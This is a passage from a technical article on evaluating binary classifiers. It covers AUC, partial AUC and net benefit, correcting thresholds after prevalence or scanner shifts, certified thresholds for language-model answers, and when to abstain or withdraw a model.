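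This is a good argument for averaging over a range, but it also illustrates a model tuned to one part of the scale. The bounded score, like a loss with all its weight on one threshold, does not penalize errors when the predicted and true probabilities are on the same side of the range, such as a predicted risk of 4% for a woman whose true risk is 40%, so the range must be right. Developers who are unsure of the range can plot the loss against the cost proportion and check whether the best model changes near the bounds.

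Few researchers use averages of this kind. Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers and found that fewer than 15% of those that evaluated binary classifiers used a proper scoring rule.

### Partial AUC and net benefit

Partial AUC restricts the average differently. It is the area under one part of the ROC curve, usually where the false positive rate is below some limit. Dividing this area by the width of that range of false positive rates gives the average true positive rate over the range, with each false positive rate weighted equally.

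The rankings Top and Bottom both have a full AUC of 0.70, but their partial AUCs are very different. Over false positive rates from 0 to 10%, the average true positive rate is 43% for Top and about 8% for Bottom. A team that can tolerate few false alarms could therefore use partial AUC to choose between them.

The true positive rate can vary widely even over a narrow range of false positive rates. In the two-normal example, it averages about 59% over false positive rates up to 10%, but it is 37% at a false positive rate of 1% and 76% at 10%. If the limit on the false positive rate is known to be 1%, the true positive rate at 1% is more useful than the average.

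Partial AUC suits people who set limits on the false positive rate. It is less suitable for those who weigh the costs of errors, because the same false positive rate can correspond to different cost proportions in different models. Flores and colleagues show that Hand's objection still applies when AUC is restricted to a range of thresholds, because the model's scores still determine the weights within that range.

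Net benefit deals with costs directly. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, give the standard formula for n cases and a probability threshold t:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The threshold also sets the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At 10%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. In the two-normal example at 10% prevalence, a threshold of 10% flags 84 of 100 positives and 143 of 900 negatives in every 1,000 people. The net benefit is 0.084 − 0.143/9, or about 0.068, which is equivalent to finding 68 positives per 1,000 people with no false positives. Flagging everybody and flagging nobody both have a net benefit of 0 here.

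Researchers usually plot net benefit against the threshold, as a decision curve, and look only at thresholds that a doctor might plausibly use. Critics of the Brier score favoured this method because only some thresholds may be relevant to a decision, such as those between about 5% and 20% for a lymph node biopsy. Flores and colleagues repeated the critics' comparison with bounded Brier scores, which ranked the models in nearly the same order as net benefit at the 5% threshold.

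The two methods are closely related. If R(c) is the expected cost at a cost proportion of c, with the two costs adding up to 1, then

net benefit = π − R(c)/(1 − c)

At any one threshold, the model with the lower expected cost therefore has the higher net benefit. Averages over a range of thresholds can rank the models differently, because net benefit divides the cost by 1 − c and so gives more weight to high thresholds. Between 5% and 20%, this weight, 1/(1 − c), rises only from 1.05 to 1.25, so the choice between the two averages matters much less there than the choice of range.

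Unlike an average over thresholds, a decision curve shows where two models cross. If one model is better at a threshold of 5% and the other at 20%, their averages may be equal, but a hospital that knows its threshold would still want to know which model to use. The bounded average is more useful when one model must serve many hospitals with different thresholds.

### Whether a stable measure means stable decisions

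Another argument for AUC is that it changes less than other measures when prevalence changes. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024) tested this with records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 2,775 of whom reoffended. Li repeatedly removed people from one class and added people to the other to make 156 datasets of the same size, with prevalences from about 8% to 83%. Li then ranked five trained models and a random guesser on each dataset by AUC and by various measures that used a threshold of 0.5.

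AUC gave the steadiest rankings. For the five trained models, the variance in rank across the datasets was 0.11 to 0.42 with AUC, 0.53 to 0.93 with accuracy, and 1.26 to 2.21 with F1. The AUC values also stayed nearly constant, apart from small fluctuations at very low prevalence. Li concludes that considering all thresholds makes evaluation more consistent.

Much of this follows from the design. Adding or removing random members of a class is label shift, which leaves the ROC curve of a given model unchanged. Li retrained the models on each dataset, but the relation between a person's features and class barely changed, so a similar ranking is unsurprising. The datasets also contain duplicates. The one with the lowest prevalence has 5,719 records of people who did not reoffend, drawn from only 3,439 people, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. This may have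 favoured models that memorise individual cases.

At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate was almost 0 at the lowest prevalence and almost 1 at the highest, while AUC hardly changed. A court that kept this threshold would go from flagging almost no future reoffenders to flagging nearly everyone, whether or not they would reoffend. Some of this change would be appropriate if false positives and false negatives were equally bad, but AUC does not measure whether it is appropriate.

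Low variance is also a weak reason to trust a ranking of models, because ranking them alphabetically would give a variance of zero. A measure is useful if its ranking changes when the best choice changes and otherwise stays the same. Since ROC curves often cross, the model with the lowest cost can differ between 8% and 83% prevalence. When it does, a measure that always ranks the same model first is wrong for some of the datasets. Li did not set costs or compare each ranking with the losses that users would face, so the experiment cannot show which measure leads to better choices.

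Li also averaged other measures over thresholds and found that the more thresholds an average included, the less it varied with prevalence. This supports the explanation for AUC's stability, but an average can be stable because changes at some thresholds offset changes at others, and someone who uses one of those thresholds is still affected by the change there.

AUC's stability is useful for the narrower purpose of judging whether a new feature helps to separate the classes. When samples differ in prevalence, a researcher can compare their AUCs more safely than their accuracies or F1 values.

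### Equal AUCs in a system without a threshold

Some systems use scores without a threshold, so an average over thresholds has no direct connection to their decisions. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, study routers that choose which of several language models should answer a request. These routers estimate the probability that each model would give a harmful answer and pick the model with the lowest estimate.

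A router can choose badly even when its estimates for each model have a high AUC. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of requests, and never to the same ones. The router scores the first model 0.8 on requests where it would do harm and 0.6 elsewhere, and the second model 0.4 and 0.2. Both sets of scores have an AUC of 1, but the router picks the second model every time because its scores are always lower, and 10% of the answers are harmful. If the router used 0.4 and 0.2 for both models, the AUCs would still be 1 and none of the answers would be harmful.

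Bhatti and Vaddina's own family of routers has the same property. They pull each estimate towards that model's average over all requests:

adjusted score = λ × estimate for this request + (1 − λ) × model's average estimate

For any λ above 0, this adjustment keeps each model's requests in the same order, so each model's AUC stays the same. But the router's choice can change. If two models have estimates of 5% and 15% for a request, and averages of 12% and 10%, the router picks the first model when λ is 1. When λ is 0.1, the adjusted scores are 11.3% and 10.5%, so it picks the second.

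The researchers therefore argue that there is no single AUC a router must reach to be safer than always using one model. The AUC needed depends on which models are available, how the router estimates harm and how the developer chose the single model for comparison. It also depends on whether the estimates for different models are on the same scale and whether their errors tend to occur on the same requests. AUC does not determine either of these last two factors, so two routers with equal AUCs can produce different amounts of harm.

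## Resetting thresholds after deployment

A high ROC curve is useful only if users can find a suitable threshold, and the data they need for that may arrive late. A breast screening service has the scores for new mammograms immediately, but some cancers are not found until a year or more later. Users who have only unlabelled scores must make assumptions about what has changed. Labels reduce the need for assumptions, but setting a reliable threshold may require thousands of them.

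### Estimating prevalence without labels

If only prevalence has changed, the share of cases flagged at the old threshold is enough to work out the new prevalence. Call that share q. With π′ as the new prevalence,

q = π′ × TPR + (1 − π′) × FPR

and therefore

π′ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the confusion-matrix method, named after the table of correct and incorrect decisions that supplies the two rates. In the two-normal example, a threshold of 1 has a true positive rate of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 15.9%. If a clinic flags 193 of its next 1,000 patients (19.3%), the estimated prevalence is (19.3 − 15.9)/(84.1 − 15.9), or 5.0%. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it almost fourfold.

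The estimate is rough. With 1,000 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 8.6%, and that ignores any error in the two rates. If the false positive rate were 17.9%, the same 193 flags would imply a prevalence of about 2%. But a rough estimate may be good enough to set a threshold. If the true prevalence is 5% and both kinds of error are equally bad, a threshold based on either end of the interval gives an error rate of 4.4% or less, compared with 15.9% for the old threshold and 4.05% for the best possible one.

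Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another method in 2002, which uses every score instead of only the flagged share. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between estimating missing labels and estimating the quantities that depend on them:

1. Start with the old prevalence as the estimate.
2. Use the prevalence correction to adjust each new case's probability to the current estimate.
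3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

When prevalence falls from 50% to 5% in a large sample from the two-normal example, the successive estimates of prevalence are 25%, 15%, 10% and so on down to 5%. This method needs calibrated probabilities. The confusion-matrix method works with any scores, as long as the true and false positive rates are accurate.

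*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues that medical imaging research has concentrated on new training methods and network designs and neglected changes in prevalence. The paper and its journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), cover 30 medical classification tasks and report that ignoring a change in prevalence could severely damage calibration, the choice of threshold and estimates of performance. The journal version also found that prevalence can be estimated accurately from the data, and that adjusting classifiers to the estimate led to better decisions than current practice, without any labels from the new setting.

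Both methods fail if the distribution of scores within each class has changed. If a new scanner lowers every score by 1, for example, the clinic flags fewer patients, and the confusion-matrix method estimates that prevalence has fallen from 50% to 15% when it has not changed. A clinic that reset its threshold to suit that estimate would catch only 19% of positives, compared with 50% if it kept the old threshold.

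### Mapping new scores onto the old distribution

For a score shift, users can instead convert each new score to the old score with the same rank. If a patient's score is higher than 70% of the scores from the new scanner, it becomes the score that was higher than 70% of those from the old one. With F_new and F_old as the cumulative distributions of the scores,

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

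When the new scanner lowers every score by 1, the median falls from 1 to 0. Adding 1 to each new score restores the old median, so the old threshold works again. The cases stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* tested this on mammograms. The researchers set a threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 cases from Hologic scanners. They then applied the model to three other makes, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each to fit the mapping and 2,500 others to test it. The average of sensitivity and specificity follows from the Youden index:

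| New scanner | Youden index before | Youden index after | Average of sensitivity and specificity before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 | 64.8% | 82.6% |
| Siemens (UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| GE (UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 | 82.2% | 82.0% |

The mapping largely restored the balance between the two rates on all three makes, bringing each rate close to the average in the last column. This was a large improvement on the IMS Giotto scanner. On the other two makes, the old threshold had also upset the balance, but correcting it reduced one kind of error and increased the other, leaving the total about the same. The mapping restores the trade-off that the developers originally chose, so it helps only if users still want that trade-off.

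The method restored the balance with as few as 250 new cases, and results were stable with 500 new cases and 1,000 old ones. Many screening sites see 500 women within days. Each scanner needs its own mapping, so that a software update on one does not affect the others. In a simulated update that sharpened the images, the researchers refitted the mapping every week on the previous two weeks' cases, and the balance recovered quickly. Hospitals may not be allowed to refit the mapping automatically, because regulators control changes to approved medical devices. Developers would have to agree the procedure with regulators in advance.

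The mapping keeps the share of cases flagged at each threshold unchanged, which is a mistake if prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence falls from 50% to 5% in the two-normal example and the scores within each class stay the same. The mapping still flags half of all cases, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold from 1 to about 0.06. The error rate rises from 15.9% to 45%. Raising the threshold to 2.47 would have cut it to 4.05%.

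The danger is much smaller when positives are rare. If prevalence doubles from 1% to 2%, the mapping shifts the threshold only from 1 to 1.03, because negatives make up nearly all of both distributions. Assuming stable prevalence is therefore fairly safe in cancer screening, but much less safe in a clinic for patients with symptoms. If users know the new prevalence, they can resample the old cases to match it before fitting the mapping.

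### Alignment on an unfamiliar logging system

A mapping also cannot repair a poor ranking. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, trained a small language model to find anomalies in computer logs. Its F1 was between 88% and 99% on logs from the three supercomputer systems used in training. They then tested it on 115,013 sessions from a distributed file system that they had kept out of training, where its AUC was 0.75. They fixed every threshold before looking at the new labels:

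| Threshold on the new system | F1 |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | 43.3% |
| Best threshold on the familiar systems | 28.4% |
| Flag the same average share as on the familiar systems | 18.2% |
| Flag the same median share as on the familiar systems | 34.6% |
| Match the centre and spread of the scores | 43.0% |

None of the methods that used the unlabelled scores beat the default, probably in part because prevalence changed. Anomalies made up about 18% of the pooled development data from the familiar systems but only about 3% of the new sessions, judging by the paper's results for a constant prediction. With that drop, a rule that keeps the flagged share constant would raise far too many false alarms.

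The larger problem is that the model gave 2,105 of the roughly 3,400 anomalous sessions in the new data an anomaly probability of 10% or less. A threshold low enough to catch most of the anomalies would also flag many normal sessions. Betthauser and colleagues conclude that aligning the scores moves the operating point but doesn't fix the mismatch between systems.

### Finding out what has changed

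Since each correction can do harm when the other is needed, users have to know which kind of shift they face. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to work this out from unlabelled images. They compare new images with a labelled reference set in two ways, by the classifier's outputs and by general visual features from a separate network. If either comparison shows a significant difference, they continue as follows:

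1. Estimate the prevalence in the new data.
2. Resample the reference set to have that prevalence.
3. Compare the visual features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute the shift to prevalence alone.
4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. Compare the classifier's outputs again, and if a difference there has disappeared, conclude that prevalence changed as well.

Comparing both the visual features and the classifier's outputs matters because the visual features alone can miss changes in prevalence. On 1,000 chest X-rays, they revealed every change in the mix of scanners or of men and women, but only 65% of changes in prevalence. The classifier's outputs revealed more of the changes in prevalence. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models that choose from a fixed list of options. A test of how often the model chose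 each option detected 95% to 99% of changes in prevalence, which tests based on confidence or internal features missed.

With 500 test images, Roschewitz and colleagues correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of changes in the images, averaged over chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They identified 75% of shifts that combined a change in prevalence with a change in the mix of men and women. Many of the shifts were large, such as a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20% of patients, and smaller shifts take more images to identify.

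Combined shifts are hard partly because the procedure has to estimate prevalence before it can be determined whether the images have changed. A change in the images can distort that estimate, as it did for the clinic with the new scanner. The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, although only a new scanner would justify realigning the scores. Hospitals can often use their equipment and patient records to identify which has changed. Comparing unlabelled images cannot rule out concept drift, because the same images may now have different correct labels.

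### Choosing a threshold with local labels

Labels from the new setting let users measure the two error rates directly. The number of labels they need depends mainly on how rare positives are. Estimating a sensitivity of about 84% to within five percentage points takes about 200 positives. To find that many, a clinic would have to label about 4,000 randomly chosen cases at 5% prevalence, or about 32,000 mammograms at the cancer rate in the Norwegian screening data.

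In screening, the false positive rate is much easier to measure than sensitivity. In the Norwegian data, the older model flagged 10.2% of all examinations, close to its false positive rate of 9.7%. A screening service can therefore keep false alarms at the level it wants with almost no labels, by monitoring the share of women flagged. It cannot check sensitivity that way, and a threshold that brings the flagged share back to normal may still miss more cancers than before.

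Once users have labels, they can tune the threshold by trying out values on the labelled cases, or recalibrate the probabilities and set the threshold from the error costs. In *Setting decision thresholds when operating conditions are uncertain*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Flach (2019) compared tuned thresholds with thresholds set directly from the costs, without recalibrating first. They used 26 datasets and averaged the loss over all relative error costs. For naive Bayes, which tends to be poorly calibrated, tuning had the lower average loss, 0.145 against 0.183. For unpruned decision trees with smoothed probabilities, tuning had the higher loss, 0.159 against 0.142, and tuning on the same data that trained the trees may have contributed to this. The choice should depend on how well calibrated the model is in the new setting, which users can also check with the labels.

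### Certified thresholds and how long they last

Some systems act only on cases whose score passes a threshold and leave the rest to people. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how many labels it takes to certify such a threshold. A certificate might state, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of the system's answers are correct. With n labelled answers and E errors among them, the threshold passes if

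P(Binomial(n, 10%) ≤ E) ≤ 5%

This is the same kind of safety margin that Tong and colleagues use for false positives. If the true error rate is 5%, a system needs 179 labelled answers for an 80% chance of passing, and it passes with up to 11 errors. Certifying 50 groups of cases at once, such as 50 types of request, takes 450 answers per group at the same error rate. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the limit, it takes 13,407 per group, or about 670,000 in total. A system can therefore meet the limit and still be unlikely to pass if too few answers are labelled.

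The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those used for certification. Priye and colleagues tested what happens otherwise with models that sort requests to a virtual assistant. Some requests are out of scope, meaning that no available category fits them. In the original data these made up 6.25% of requests. The table shows results for a target precision of 90%, where precision is the share of answers that are correct and coverage is the share of requests that get an answer:

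| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| | Reweight the old cases, new proportions known | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| | Reweight the old cases, new proportions estimated | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Correct outcomes change, severity 5% | Recertify with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Correct outcomes change, severity 10% | Recertify with new labels | No threshold passed | 0% |

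After the label shift, old labels were enough to meet the 90% target again, but only when the researchers knew the new label proportions exactly. When they used estimated proportions, the system answered more requests and fell short of the target.

The change in outcomes was a form of concept drift. The researchers turned some of the model's confident correct answers into errors but left the requests themselves unchanged, so unlabelled data did not show the change. New labels restored the target at a severity of 5%, but almost half of requests then went unanswered.

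Monitoring was too slow to protect users in the meantime. With labels for 5% of the traffic, a monitor detected a change of severity 2.5% within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a single conventional statistical test needs about 670 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At one label for every 20 answers, collecting them takes more than 13,000 answers, by which time the change will have caused over 300 extra errors. A monitor that tests repeatedly needs even more labelled answers, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

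Certified thresholds can still be useful after the data shift, even though the guarantee no longer applies. Saeed and colleagues certified thresholds for an error rate of at most 10% and applied them to nine changed test sets, using three training runs of each of two language models. When the score was the probability of the model's preferred option, the smaller model exceeded 10% in 15 of 27 tests and the larger in 5. When the score also accounted for the runner-up and the number of options, the counts fell to 5 and 3. The certification procedure was the same, so the improvement came from the new score, whose meaning varied less between tasks.

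The counts fell to 3 and 2 when the researchers certified one threshold on familiar data and another on two unfamiliar datasets set aside for calibration, then applied the stricter threshold to every case. They noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. At a stricter limit of 5%, thresholds certified on familiar data alone let the models answer almost none of the changed cases.

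### When the error costs are uncertain

Resetting a threshold also requires the current error costs, which users may know only roughly. Ferri and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that assigns a message an 80% probability of being spam. The user believes that blocking a good message costs $0.28 and letting spam through costs $0.04. The threshold is then 87.5%, so the filter delivers the message. If the true costs are $0.21 and $0.07, the threshold should be 75%, so the filter should have blocked it.

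A user can minimise expected cost by averaging the plausible costs and setting the threshold from the averages. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss is equally likely to cost 1 or 9. The average cost of a miss is 5, so the threshold should be 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Averaging the thresholds for the two possibilities, 50% and 10%, would give 30%, which is too high because it gives too little weight to the possibility that a miss costs 9.

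Ferri and colleagues examine what happens when users treat an uncertain estimate of the cost proportion as exact. In the extreme case, the estimate is unrelated to the true costs. If users of a calibrated model then set the threshold equal to the estimate, the average loss doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22 in the two-normal example. Keeping the threshold at 50% gives a loss of 0.16, so users would do better to ignore such an estimate.

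Uncertainty about costs can also change which method of setting thresholds is best. Ferri and colleagues show this with a decision tree for spam. If users think that one kind of error makes up 15% of the combined cost, thresholds set from the tree's probabilities appear to have a loss of about 0.1, compared with about 0.2 for thresholds tuned on the training data. If the true share is 40%, the loss for the probability-based thresholds rises to just over 0.3, while the loss for the tuned thresholds stays at about 0.2. The test set had only about 46 emails, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

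### Abstaining or withdrawing the model

A system that can refer cases to a person can use two thresholds and refer the cases that fall between them. Suppose a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.3, including the cost of the person's mistakes. Referral is worthwhile when both automatic decisions have an expected cost above 0.3, which happens when the probability that a case is positive is between 3.3% and 70%. In the two-normal example at 10% prevalence, the system would refer 36% of cases, and the average cost per case would fall from 0.29 to 0.17. If a referral cost more than 0.9, it would never be worthwhile.

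The referral rule has the same weakness as a single threshold. If a new scanner lowers every score by 1 and nobody notices, the share of positives that the system dismisses without a second opinion rises from 6% to 28%. The share of all cases it refers falls from 36% to 14%, so staff would see their workload drop even though the system had become less reliable.

Abstention also fails when a model is confidently wrong. On the unfamiliar logs, Lev-3B was at least 90% confident about 98% of sessions, including most of the anomalies it missed. In two of Saeed and colleagues' test sets, the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, their full system still answered about 60% of the cases.

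If no threshold can be trusted, users can stop acting on the model's output. They should first compare the model with whatever would replace it, such as human readers, an older model or flagging nobody. After the fall in prevalence from 50% to 5%, for example, keeping the old threshold causes three times as many errors as flagging nobody. A user who cannot yet reset the threshold should therefore stop using the model's output if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. The model can still score cases without affecting decisions, as Google's system did in the London trial, while staff collect the labels needed to set a new threshold.
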